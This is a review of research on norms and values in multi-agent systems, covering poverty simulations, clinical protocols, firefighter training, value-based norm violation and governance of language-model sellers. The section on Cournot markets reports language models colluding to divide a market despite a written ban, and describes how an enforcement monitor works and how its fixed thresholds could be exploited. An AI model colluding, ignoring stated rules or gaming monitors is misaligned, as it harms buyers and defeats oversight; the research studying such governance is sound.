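In 2017 the philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word "aporophobia" for the fear and rejection of poor people. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024), in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, simulated part of Barcelona to test whether laws that express this attitude increase wealth inequality. According to an earlier paper on the model's design, *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023), local charities helped identify such laws.

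Each run has 100 agents, who represent residents of the Sarrià-Sant Gervasi, Gràcia, Les Corts and Eixample districts. The researchers drew the agents' ages, incomes, rents and other characteristics at random from distributions based on the city's open data. Charities supplied figures for people missing from the city's records, such as homeless people and immigrants without an address. Every agent is employed, unemployed, retired or homeless.

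The agents act to meet needs such as food, shelter and friendship. A need becomes more urgent the longer an agent neglects it, and the agent chooses the available action with the highest score:

score = Σ (satisfaction expected from the action × urgency of the need × importance of the need)

Suppose food has an urgency of 0.8 and an importance of 1, while friendship has an urgency of 0.5 and an importance of 0.6. A trip to the grocer that fully satisfies the need for food scores 0.8. An evening out that fully satisfies friendship and a third of the need for food scores about 0.57, so the agent goes shopping if it can afford the food. Agents make these choices only from 5 pm, because the model fixes their working hours and makes them all sleep at night.

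Legal experts from the charities classified six policies as discriminatory or not. Their classification is a declared link between policy and value, as in norm selection, but the researchers then used simulation to measure each policy's effect on equality.

| Policy | Discriminatory? | Effect on an agent | Change in the Gini index when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | No | Adds 700 a month | Decrease |
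| Minimum income | No | Adds 735 a month if the agent has no money | About +3.5% |
| Housing for the homeless | No | Provides a home after a month | About +3.5% |
| Fine for sleeping on the street or petty crime | Yes | Takes 500 | About +3.5% |
| Prison for those who cannot pay the fine | Yes | Imprisons the agent and adds a debt of 500 | +18.3% |
| Eviction | Yes | Removes the home of an agent with no money | +4.7% |

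Aguilera and colleagues simulated all 64 combinations of these policies ten times each, with each run covering four months. Compared with having none of the policies, the three non-discriminatory ones together lowered the Gini index by 18.8%, to about 0.41, while the three discriminatory ones together raised it by 20.8%.

Osman cites this as showing that discriminatory policies lead to greater inequality. The results for single policies support the narrower conclusion that most of the increase comes from imprisonment and that only unemployment benefit lowers the index by itself. The minimum income and housing policies raised the index about as much as the fine did, but these increases are about the size of the variation between runs and may be due to chance. The highest index, 0.600, came from combining the three discriminatory policies with the minimum income and housing policies. The charities'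 classification is therefore a poor guide to how an individual policy affects inequality.

The model also cannot separate the effect of discrimination from the effect of the financial loss to poor people. A policy that takes 500 from people with almost nothing will tend to increase inequality, whatever policymakers' attitudes toward the poor. Isolating the effect of discrimination would require comparing policies that cost poor people the same amount but differ in whether they single out the poor.

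Simulating the policies together shows an interaction that separate scores would miss. Unemployment benefit alone cut the proportion of agents in the lowest wealth band from about 24% to 8%, and all of those left were homeless. The housing policy gives homeless agents a home and reclassifies them as unemployed, so they can claim the benefit. With all three non-discriminatory policies, the proportion fell to 7%, and nearly all of those left were unemployed. But in the simplified code that the researchers published, the benefit depends only on being unemployed. The real benefit also requires past contributions, and many people who have just left the street may not have made enough.

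This evidence comes from a simulation, and Aguilera and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They assume that the authorities apply every policy perfectly, and they measure only wealth, which is one part of poverty. The four districts also leave out the Raval neighbourhood, where most of Barcelona's homeless people are.

Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, propose a new model, set in the Raval, for judging policies by what people are able to do and be. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In their first example, two sick people want medical care, but a rule denies primary care to the one who is not registered with the city. The Gini index would not show this difference if the two had the same money. The researchers are working with charities, and one charity's lawyer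 shared a proposed law on homelessness with them. So far they have published only the plan and this small example.

### What doctors mean by doing good

A hospital protocol is a set of norms for treating patients in given conditions. Many doctors judge treatment by four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979:

- **Beneficence:** do what benefits the patient most.
- **Non-maleficence:** avoid harm, or keep it to a minimum.
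- **Autonomy:** respect the patient's own decisions.
- **Justice:** distribute benefits and burdens fairly, without discrimination.

None of the four always comes first. Surgery may save a patient's life, for instance, but it always does some harm, so a surgeon has to weigh beneficence against non-maleficence in each case.

In 2023 and 2024, researchers spent several months with three doctors from Hospital del Mar, Barcelona, trying to turn the principles into formulas. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, reports that this took a great deal of time and captured only three people's views. The work did produce a list of what the formulas should take into account.

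Beneficence and non-maleficence depend on how a treatment changes the patient's condition. The doctors helped to choose 13 characteristics that apply whatever the illness, such as frailty, pain and the ability to eat and wash without help. The simplest formula adds up the improvements:

alignment = Σ (level before treatment − level after treatment)

Lower levels are better, so if pain falls from 2 to 0 but frailty rises from 0 to 1, the treatment scores 2 − 1 = 1.

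Autonomy depends on how the staff behave. The doctors identified three norms: inform the patient unless they prefer not to know, respect their wishes about treatment, and do not pressure them. The medical team would record whether each norm was kept. But the study's three variables cover only whether the patient understood the instructions, was informed about the options and decided without pressure, not whether the staff then did what the patient wanted. A formula based on these variables could give the highest autonomy score to a team that informed a patient properly and then operated despite the patient's refusal.

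The researchers left justice undefined because judging whether one patient was treated fairly requires comparing that patient with others. They hoped the study would help identify norms for justice.

The study was designed to learn the formulas from the judgements of more people:

1. Five professionals each review 15 real cases and mark those where the principles may conflict. The researchers vary the details of these cases to create about 150 realistic ones.
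2. Ten doctors and nurses each receive 15 of the new cases, with a diagnosis and a proposed treatment, and predict how the patient's condition will change.
3. Each of them then receives 45 different cases with the predicted changes but no diagnosis. For each principle, they say whether the treatment promoted it, demoted it or did not affect it. Three people judge every case.
4. A program codes the answers as 1, −1 or 0 and searches for a formula that reproduces them.

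The program can combine the patient's characteristics by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It rates each candidate formula by:

rating = fit with the answers − λ × number of operations

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. The penalty makes the program less likely to produce a long formula that matches these cases by accident and fails on new ones.

Step 3 leaves out the diagnosis because the researchers and doctors suspect that it doesn't matter once the patient's condition is known. They included a range of illnesses partly to test this. Even if they are right, the formula will describe only what ten professionals at one hospital think. No patients take part, which is a serious omission, especially for autonomy, because a patient may feel pressured by a conversation that a doctor considers neutral.

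### From a formula to a protocol

Scoring a whole protocol also requires knowing how likely each treatment is to lead to each new condition. Osman describes using a multi-objective Markov decision process, a model that contains these probabilities and scores every step separately for each value. A program finds the possible courses of treatment under the protocol, adds up the scores along each one, and averages the totals, weighted by each course's probability. The protocol then has one score per principle, so a hospital could see that a revision improves beneficence but reduces autonomy.

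Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols*, go further and use a program to write the protocol. It first learns from clinicians' judgements how far each treatment is likely to promote each principle. For every patient condition, it then discards any treatment that another dominates. Suppose a frail patient has refused surgery, and the program gives these scores, which are invented for illustration:

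| Treatment | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Comfort care | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A drug with side effects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The program discards the drug because comfort care dominates it. A user then chooses one of the two remaining treatments, and the protocol makes it obligatory for patients in that condition.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues go too far in saying that such a protocol is aligned with all four principles by construction. The protocol still includes surgery that goes directly against the patient's wishes, because no other treatment matches its benefit. A hospital could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each principle. The method also chooses a treatment for each condition separately, by its immediate effect. An operation that scores badly today may make the patient much better off next month, but the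 program would count that benefit only if it scored the whole course of treatment.

The 2025 paper presents the method without patient data and leaves testing it on Hospital del Mar's protocols for future work. VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols*, a page from the European project that helped fund the research, describes a planned tool that would comment on treatments as doctors consider them. The tool would connect to software the hospital already uses to help patients and staff agree on how intensive treatment should be. The published work includes detailed consultation with doctors and a study design, but no evidence that the advice improves care.

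### Training firefighters in the brigade's values

In the hospital project, the program learns values from the professionals. In *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training*, Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) use similar methods to teach an organisation's values to its recruits. They argue that recruits may learn these values in a classroom and still fail to act on them in a fire.

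Researchers worked with members of the Catalan Fire Brigade to choose two values that often conflict. Professionalism means following procedures, including those that keep firefighters safe. Proximity means understanding the local community and responding quickly to its needs. No suitable data existed, so the researchers relied on experts and scored actions against each value by hand. For example, updating one's knowledge of the building scores 1 for professionalism but −0.5 for proximity, because it delays the rescue.

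The trainee faces a moderate fire with four people inside, poor visibility and equipment that is not ready. The simulation has 400 possible states and five actions. The table applies the published rules to two ways of responding, assuming that the fire doesn't grow by itself:

| | Goes in at once | Prepares first |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Two evacuations | Prepare equipment, update knowledge, contain the fire twice, four evacuations |
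| People rescued | 2 | 4 |
| Firefighter's health | Incapacitated | Unhurt |
| Total for professionalism | Less than 2 | 7.1 |
| Total for proximity | 2 | 3.8 |
| Average proximity per action | 1 | About 0.48 |

Under the published rules, no occupant can die while waiting, so preparing first earns a higher total score for both values and the dilemma largely disappears. If scores are averaged instead, the trainee who goes in at once gets a perfect score for proximity even after leaving two people in the fire, because the scores are based on actions, not outcomes. Osman and colleagues describe a cumulative score, but a trainer would need to know exactly how the program calculates it before relying on the program's feedback.

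A more basic objection is that the brigade's values may be wrong. Osman and colleagues mention that many fire services in Ecuador traditionally emphasise self-sacrifice, while the Catalan brigade puts firefighters' safety first. The same software could train Ecuadorian recruits to take risks that Catalan instructors would teach them to avoid. The software measures how far a recruit departs from the organisation's priorities but cannot determine whether the recruit's priorities are better.

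A fire service has good reason to want consistency, since firefighters depend on one another and the public should get the same service from every crew. The researchers also suggest using the scores to revise the brigade's protocols, but the revisions would still aim to fit them to the values the brigade has chosen. If experienced firefighters kept making the same "mistake" in the simulation, the brigade could treat that as a reason to reconsider its priorities.

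The researchers have implemented the system and simulated firefighters' actions, but at publication they had not yet tried it in real training, which they hoped to do with the Catalan brigade. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have since used the scenario to test a program that infers the meaning of values from examples of behaviour. Inferring values this way could eventually replace setting the scores by hand. These tests were also simulations, so they do not show whether training with the system changes what firefighters do at a real fire.

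## Agents that weigh a norm against the values behind it

The most serious alternative to governing agents by norms alone is to also give them the values those norms serve. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) propose this in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, so that a software agent can decide when to break a norm and justify doing so. Similarly, a firefighter who knows why a procedure exists can tell when following it would defeat its purpose.

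### Why rules run out

Bench-Capon and Modgil borrow an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A council can put bollards at the entrance and prove that no car will get in. But if a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards will keep out the ambulance, and the visitor may die because of a rule meant to protect visitors. If the council used a sign and a fine instead, the ambulance could get in, but the fine would discourage its driver from entering.

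The earlier paper *Rules are Made to be Broken* distinguishes two purposes of sanctions. A library fine can work as a charge, which the reader pays to keep the book longer. Other sanctions are deterrents, meant to make violation not worth it. An agent with a good reason to break a norm can accept the sanction or expect the authority to waive it. Authorities often refuse to waive it, as dissidents such as Gandhi and Mandela found.

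The council could write an exception for ambulances, but Bench-Capon and Modgil, like Slavkovik and colleagues, argue that nobody can foresee every case. They still want norms, and they follow the philosopher R. M. Hare in treating a norm as the stored result of earlier moral thinking, which saves people from working everything out again in ordinary situations. When an unusual case justifies a violation, its main features can become a new exception to the norm.

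### Arguments from a labelled diagram

The agent reasons from a diagram of states and joint actions, called an action-based alternating transition system. A joint action is everything the agents do at the same moment, whether or not they are cooperating. The diagram uses joint actions because a car that changes lane may pass safely or crash, depending on what the other driver does.

Each arrow in the diagram is a transition from one state to another, and carries a label for every value:

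δ(q, q′, v) = +, − or =

Here q and q′ are the states before and after, and v is the value. The label is + if the transition promotes the value, − if it demotes it and = if it does neither. The agent then works in three stages:

1. **Formulating the problem.** It draws the diagram for its situation, using its own beliefs about causes and effects and its own values.
2. **Settling the facts.** It decides, or assumes, what state it is in and what the other agents will do.
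3. **Choosing an option.** It turns the labels into arguments for and against each action, and finds out which arguments survive.

The arguments follow a scheme, typically of the form "we should do this, because it will achieve that goal and so promote this value". Others argue for keeping a goal that already holds, making one possible on the next move, or avoiding an action that in itself demotes a value. Another agent can object that the facts are different, that the action won't have that result, or that the result doesn't promote the value.

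Conflicting arguments attack each other, but argument A defeats argument B only if the value behind A ranks at least as high as the value behind B. Bench-Capon and Modgil call a ranking of values an audience, because the same argument can persuade one audience and fail with another. If no loop of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value behind them, each audience accepts exactly one set of arguments, and that set is never empty.

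### The ant and the grasshopper

Their main example is Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer there is plenty to eat. Growing food for the winter takes all summer and produces a surplus. The surplus won't keep until the next year, so those who worked hold a feast when winter ends. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper plays. In winter the grasshopper asks for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper dies.

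In summer, each of them has four arguments to consider:

- Don't play, because you may starve. (Life)
- Work, because you can then feast. (Pleasure)
- Play, because it is fun. (Pleasure)
- Don't work, because it is unpleasant. (Pleasure)

An agent that ranks life above pleasure will work, since the argument from life defeats both arguments for playing. If the agent ranks pleasure above life, the method gives no clear answer, because the argument from life fails and the other three form a loop in which pleasure now conflicts with pleasure later. The agent would need a further preference between pleasure now and pleasure later.

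A grasshopper that plays in summer risks starving, but the ant may share its food. Suppose the society forbids playing. It can survive indefinitely if everyone obeys, but a grasshopper may still play and hope the ant will share. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations in which norms collapse unless agents punish both violators and those who fail to punish them. The society therefore adds a norm against giving food to anyone who asks for it. This second norm discourages playing because a grasshopper that plays can now expect to starve.

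It also creates a harder choice for the ant, which has to let the grasshopper die or break the norm. The answer depends on which values the ant recognises and how it ranks them:

| The ant's view | What it does |
|---|---|
| Its own pleasure matters more than the grasshopper's life | Refuses |
| The grasshopper's life matters more than its own pleasure | Gives food |
| Refusing promotes justice, which matters more than the grasshopper's life | Refuses |
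| Giving promotes mercy, which matters more than justice | Gives food |
| The grasshopper's singing was a service, so paying for it is just | Gives food |

Bench-Capon and Modgil reject the first view as selfish, on the principle that nobody should put a minor value of their own above a more important value of someone else. They consider the others defensible. An ant that values the grasshopper's life above its own feast, and sees no injustice in helping, is justified in breaking the norm. Mercy is also the lesson of the parable of the Prodigal Son, which they represent with the same diagram. They suggest a compromise in which the ant must grant a first request for food but refuse a second, which would require agents to have a record of past requests.

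The table also shows a weakness, because an agent that wants to break a norm has an incentive to look for a value that excuses it. Justice was added to the diagram to defend the refusal better than the ant's pleasure could, but describing the singing differently makes justice count against the refusal. Agents can still argue about the labels as well as the ranking.

New values can change norms. Once the society distinguishes culture from idleness, and ants are willing to pay for songs, the ban on playing becomes a duty either to work or to play in ways that others value. Paying for songs also requires a norm that agents keep their agreements. But if the harvest fails, an ant that has promised to feed a singer must either starve or break its promise. Bench-Capon and Modgil quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that someone in urgent need may lawfully take another's property, and conclude that the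 ant could justify either choice. An ant with a surplus could not use need to justify breaking its promise.

### Passing an obstacle

In an example of the method, a British driver finds a stationary obstacle in the left-hand lane while another car approaches. Both cars can still stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The values are the progress and safety of each driver and the safety of pedestrians.

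| The driver | The oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows | Does anything | The driver's progress and safety |
| Stops | Does anything | The driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | The other driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane | The other driver's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
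| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

The law requiring drivers to keep left exists to promote progress and safety, but every way of obeying it here has some drawback for the driver, who therefore has a reason to consider breaking it. If a car is approaching, a driver who ranks safety first will stop. If the road is clear, changing lane harms nobody and is better than waiting or mounting the pavement. The driver can therefore use the method to decide both when to break the norm and how.

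A rule-maker could have foreseen this case, however, and written "keep left unless you are passing an obstacle and the road is clear". The ambulance is a better example of an unexpected event, but it is harder for the agent, which has no argument for entering the park if its diagram leaves out the patient. Reasoning from values lets the agent draw a new diagram when the situation arises, but this is an advantage over a fixed rule only if the agent notices the facts that matter.

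The labels also don't record how much an action promotes or demotes a value, so scratching a wing mirror and killing a pedestrian are both labelled as demoting safety. Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that recording degrees might be desirable and leave this for later work. For uncertain outcomes they suggest calculating expected values, which would require numbers that the labels don't provide.

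A reckless driver might change lane anyway and rely on the other car to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil say it is normally acceptable to assume that the other driver is less reckless, but if both drivers assume this, they crash. Every agent that may break a traffic law on its own judgement makes the road less predictable for the others.

### What a host would have to trust

The host of an open system cannot install values in agents that other people wrote, which is why Montes and Sierra preferred norms. The host also cannot choose how those agents rank values. Bench-Capon and Modgil treat agents as proxies that hold the values of the people they represent, since a program that anyone can copy has little reason to value its own life. They also want agents to rank values in a way that society accepts, but the owner of a trading agent may put profit first, and nobody else can correct that.

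The method also needs a lot of explicit information. The driver's choice involves 25 joint actions and five values, so the agent needs 125 labels for that one decision, while a norm for the same situation can be stated in a sentence.

Even with complete information, the host has to trust the agent's judgement. An agent that can construct moral arguments can also use them to excuse a violation it committed for other reasons. A taxi that runs a red light could claim that its passenger needed a hospital, and the host might never learn whether that was the real reason.

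These objections are strongest against replacing norms, which Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose. A host could keep its norms and fines and let an agent appeal after a violation. It could then find out whether the passenger was ill without reading the taxi's code. This works when the facts are easy to check and the harm is small enough to put right later. When one manufacturer builds the agents and is responsible for them, as with driverless cars, the host's problem of access mostly disappears, and the case for building in values is stronger. But Bench-Capon and Modgil support that case with examples worked out on paper, not with tests on running agents.

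### Whose ranking, and for how long

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest finding acceptable rankings of values in court decisions and moral stories. A judge's choice between two conflicting precedents often shows which value the law puts first, and programs can search for the ranking that best explains a set of cases. They prefer these sources to statistical learning from large datasets, which is good at finding rules but not the exceptions that matter here. Stories are a less clear guide than Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest, since the idler starves in the fable but is forgiven in the parable.

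They accept that a society may contain several reasonable rankings, and think some variety may be useful because different agents could take different roles. This variety also means agents will disagree about whether a norm is good. Montes, Osman and Sierra proposed in 2024 that agents should assess norms from one another's value perspectives. A norm's alignment then depends on whose values an agent uses to judge it. For example, an ant that puts justice first will approve of the ban on giving food, while one that puts mercy first will not. If the first ant can judge the ban by the second ant's values, it can predict who will break the ban and suggest a version both could accept.

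To do this, an agent has to work out the values of other agents whose programs it cannot read, so it faces much the same difficulty as the host. An agent can also understand another's values without respecting them. For example, a seller that knows a buyer values loyalty could use that knowledge to charge more.

A ranking that is right today may also become outdated. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) object to treating values as fixed preferences. Culture, major life events and people's own behaviour can all change what they value. As people become more concerned about the environment, for instance, a system may have to give sustainability more weight than its designers did.

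Tzeng and Dignum also point out that people compromise in the short term and return to their values later. They describe an employee who values transparency but withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager tells her to. A program that learned her values only from that negotiation would wrongly infer that she cares little about transparency. If she withheld information for years, that inference might be right. Tzeng and Dignum argue that systems should reason about values over long periods, but their position paper does not specify how long a system should wait before deciding that someone's values have changed.

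People can appeal to the same value and reach opposite conclusions, like the friends who disagreed about whether a private car or car sharing was safer. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a factory that one person defends as good for the community because it brings jobs and another opposes as bad for the community because it pollutes.

### Keeping norms and values in step

Ajmeri and colleagues warned that a good match between norms and values may not last. They call this match value-norm equilibrium, a state in which members can act on their values while complying with the norms. They treat each person or organisation and the software agent acting for it as a single member, with the person or organisation accountable for what the pair does.

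A system can be out of equilibrium from the start because its members want different things, because the norms reflect only some members' values, or because people don't know what they value until they have to act. It can also drift out later, for example when new technology or legislation changes the norms. Ajmeri and colleagues illustrate the possible mismatches mainly with examples from a pandemic:

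| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated despite a religious objection |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone who opposes it |
| A person's values and society's | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
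| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

Counting violations would miss several of these mismatches. A person who gets vaccinated against their beliefs is still complying, and a high compliance rate may mean that people accept a norm or that they fear the penalty. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want to combine several signs of mismatch, including repeated violations, open challenges to a norm, falling trust in institutions and whether people think enforcement is fair. They also suggest that members could deliberately break a norm in low-risk ways and explain why. The justified violations that Bench-Capon and Modgil defend would then provide evidence for improving the norm.

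They would use these signs to calculate indices of misalignment for individuals, for groups and over time. They give no formulas, though the choice would matter a great deal. If 99 passengers are content without masks and one lung patient can no longer travel, a simple average would show almost no misalignment. Ajmeri and colleagues say the group index should account for minorities, but don't explain how.

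The indices are supposed to show when a system is approaching one of two tipping points. At one, changes in members' values force the norms to change, for example because people have lost confidence that the organisation can keep them safe. At the other, a successful norm changes what people value. Nobody has yet worked out where these tipping points are.

Ajmeri and colleagues propose two remedies. First, the organisation can revise its norms by identifying which ones cause the mismatch, searching for alternatives and letting members deliberate over them. Existing revision methods mostly respond to poor compliance or poor results, whereas this one would respond to a conflict with values. Second, a member agent that repeatedly cannot find a course of action that satisfies both its values and the norms would re-examine how it ranks those values and, where necessary, consult the person it represents.

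They argue that a system needs both. An organisation whose members never reconsider anything would have to keep rewriting its norms to suit passing demands, or make them ever more rigid and complicated. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but if norms or values change too quickly, members can no longer coordinate.

Reflection, unlike revision, risks becoming manipulation. Ajmeri and colleagues describe "influencing the values" of members, and they suggest that organisations include the misalignment indices among the objectives they optimise. A platform whose users object to surveillance could then persuade them to care less about privacy, which would improve its score as much as giving up the surveillance and may be cheaper. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to be transparent, involve people and preserve their autonomy. However, their paper is a research agenda of six challenges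 and contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence that a system could tell reflection from manipulation, or that reflection and revision would realign norms and values.

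## Language-model sellers under rules enforced from outside

A host that cannot trust an agent's values can still try to make breaking a norm unprofitable. In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs*, using language models to run competing firms in a simulated market. Some firms were given a written ban on collusion, while others faced a program that monitored the market and fined them. The written ban made little difference, but enforcement greatly reduced the signs of collusion.

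### Why restricting output pays

In a Cournot market, each seller chooses how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of 40 a unit, and the price is 100 minus half the total output.

| Output of seller 1 | Output of seller 2 | Price | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 800 | 800 |
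| 30 | 30 | 70 | 900 | 900 |
| 45 | 30 | 62.50 | 1,012.50 | 675 |

When both sellers make 40 units, neither can earn more by changing its output alone. Economists call this the Cournot–Nash equilibrium and use it as the benchmark for sellers that don't coordinate. If both cut back to 30, they earn more and buyers pay more. Either seller could then gain at the other's expense by raising its output to 45, so the arrangement lasts only if both stay at 30.

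Pierucci and colleagues used a two-product version from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. Firm 1 makes product A for 40 and product B for 50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. With the same price formula, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about 1,444 a round. If they divided the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, they would earn 1,800 each and buyers would pay 70 per unit instead of about 63. Lin and colleagues reported that language models divided the market in all ten runs with unequal costs like these, although nobody told them to and they could not exchange messages.

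### The governance graph

A governance graph is a map of the official states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It is based on electronic institutions like the fish market, but it mostly punishes bad behaviour instead of blocking it. Before the market opens, the system publishes the graph in a file called the manifest, together with the fines, time limits and conditions for each move. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations. Another, the Controller, applies sanctions and can make only the moves that the manifest lists. A firm might go through these states:

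1. **Active.** The firm is in good standing. The Oracle checks the public figures for four signs: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
2. **Warning.** The Oracle finds evidence of collusion, and the Controller issues a public warning, which costs the firm nothing.
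3. **Fined.** If the problem continues, the firm loses 35% of its profit for the round. The rate can rise to 75% and then 100%, and the minimum fine is $200.
4. **Suspended.** If the firm still persists, the Controller can remove it from the market for a period such as five rounds.
5. **Credited.** A fined firm can earn a credit by improving for two rounds in a row. Spending the credit lowers its fine by one level and can lead back to good standing. Warnings and suspensions also expire.

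The Controller records each case, its evidence and the resulting move in a log that nobody can edit. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which version of the rules applied. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

The design aims to satisfy a simple condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

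Here *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, dividing the market brings in about 356 more per round, and a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630. If that fine were the only sanction, colluding would be more profitable than competing unless the chance of being fined were at least 56%.

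### A rule in the prompt and a rule with consequences

Pierucci and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained an instruction for each firm to maximise its long-run profit, but no rules about competition. In the second, called Constitutional, the prompt also contained a ban on collusion, market division and output restriction, and a warning that somebody might be monitoring the firms' decisions, but no penalties. In the third, called Institutional, the governance graph was in force.

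The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which gave six configurations. Each configuration had 15 runs, for a total of 90 per condition.

The researchers looked for market division in two ways. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares in a product, which gives 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. They measured specialisation by dividing the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs by their mean, which gives 0 if the firm makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one product. Each score is then compared with the competitive benchmark:

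excess = (observed − benchmark) / benchmark

From these figures, they assigned each run to a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run reaches tier 4 if specialisation is more than 150% above its benchmark, if concentration is more than 80% above its benchmark, or if specialisation is more than 100% above and concentration is more than 50% above. A complete division of the market puts specialisation about 267% above its benchmark and concentration about 86% above.

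The effect sizes in the table are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large.

| Measure | No rule | Stated rule | Enforced rule | Effect size, enforced against none | Effect size, enforced against stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
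| Excess specialisation (higher of the two firms) | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Excess specialisation (average of the two firms) | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 1.46 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% | – | – |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% | – | – |
| Total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 | – | – |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six configurations. A test that treated each configuration as a single observation gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six observations. The stated rule lowered the average tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast playing against itself but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

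The firms could read the ban in every round, but 44% of runs still ended in the severe tier. A host may therefore still need monitors and fines, even though adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest way to give a language model a norm.

The Controller took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs, so enforcement did not work by threat alone. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. The average of nearly five fines per run suggests that many firms changed course only after being fined, or did not change at all.

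### What the comparison leaves open

The firms in the third condition faced fines, but they also received an updated notice every round with the advice to "Diversify across commodities". The stated rule banned specialisation but included no feedback. A further condition with the notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

The Oracle also monitored concentration and specialisation, the same two measures that determined the tiers. Before the main experiment, Pierucci and colleagues tried several versions of the institution and kept one that reduced severe market division. They then collected new runs, which was good practice, but the result still mainly shows that firms respond to fines for the behaviour being measured.

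Firms can overcharge without behaving that way. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. Each product then sells for 70, as much as in a divided market, and each firm earns 1,500, more than it would by competing. The run would still be in tier 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates. The Oracle might detect that their outputs were unusually similar, but that would not change the tier.

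The opposite error is also possible. Lin and colleagues often saw firms settle on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm favors a different product in this way, the run is in tier 4, even though the price is only 57.50, below the competitive price of about 63.

The profits raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned over a whole run about 27.6 times what competing firms would earn in one round. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds. If they lasted 28 or more, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than competitors would have. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that enforcement reduced market division, but only weak evidence that it saved buyers money. Profits were lower under enforcement, but the fines may partly explain the difference.

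The market was also unusually easy to police. The researchers had set demand and costs, so they could calculate how competing firms would behave, whereas a real regulator would have to estimate this. There were only two firms, and the Oracle tracked every unit they produced. By contrast, *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a network of agents that people run independently across the internet, and found evidence of at most 19% of the 64 governance functions on a checklist.

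Pierucci and colleagues warn that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds. For example, a firm with 77% of a product's sales would still meet one condition for relief from a fine, a concentration score of no more than 0.65. The three models were small, fast ones from 2025. More capable models might be better at finding such loopholes, though they might also be better at working out that compliance is profitable.

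### Recognising a violation

Market division appears in the figures, so the Oracle could detect it with simple arithmetic. Many norms, however, require a judgement about what somebody did, and a host may want language models to make it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room. The models had to identify the norm and say, among other things, whether somebody had broken it and whether anyone had scolded the offender.

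The models answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for the written stories and 83.58% for the comic strips. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% and 92.5%. The models were weakest on stories in which somebody punishes bystanders for letting an offender off. Their median accuracy on these was 75%, compared with 95.8% on stories about ordinary violations. This weakness matters in practice wherever norms depend on such punishment, as in the simulations that Bench-Capon and Modgil cite.

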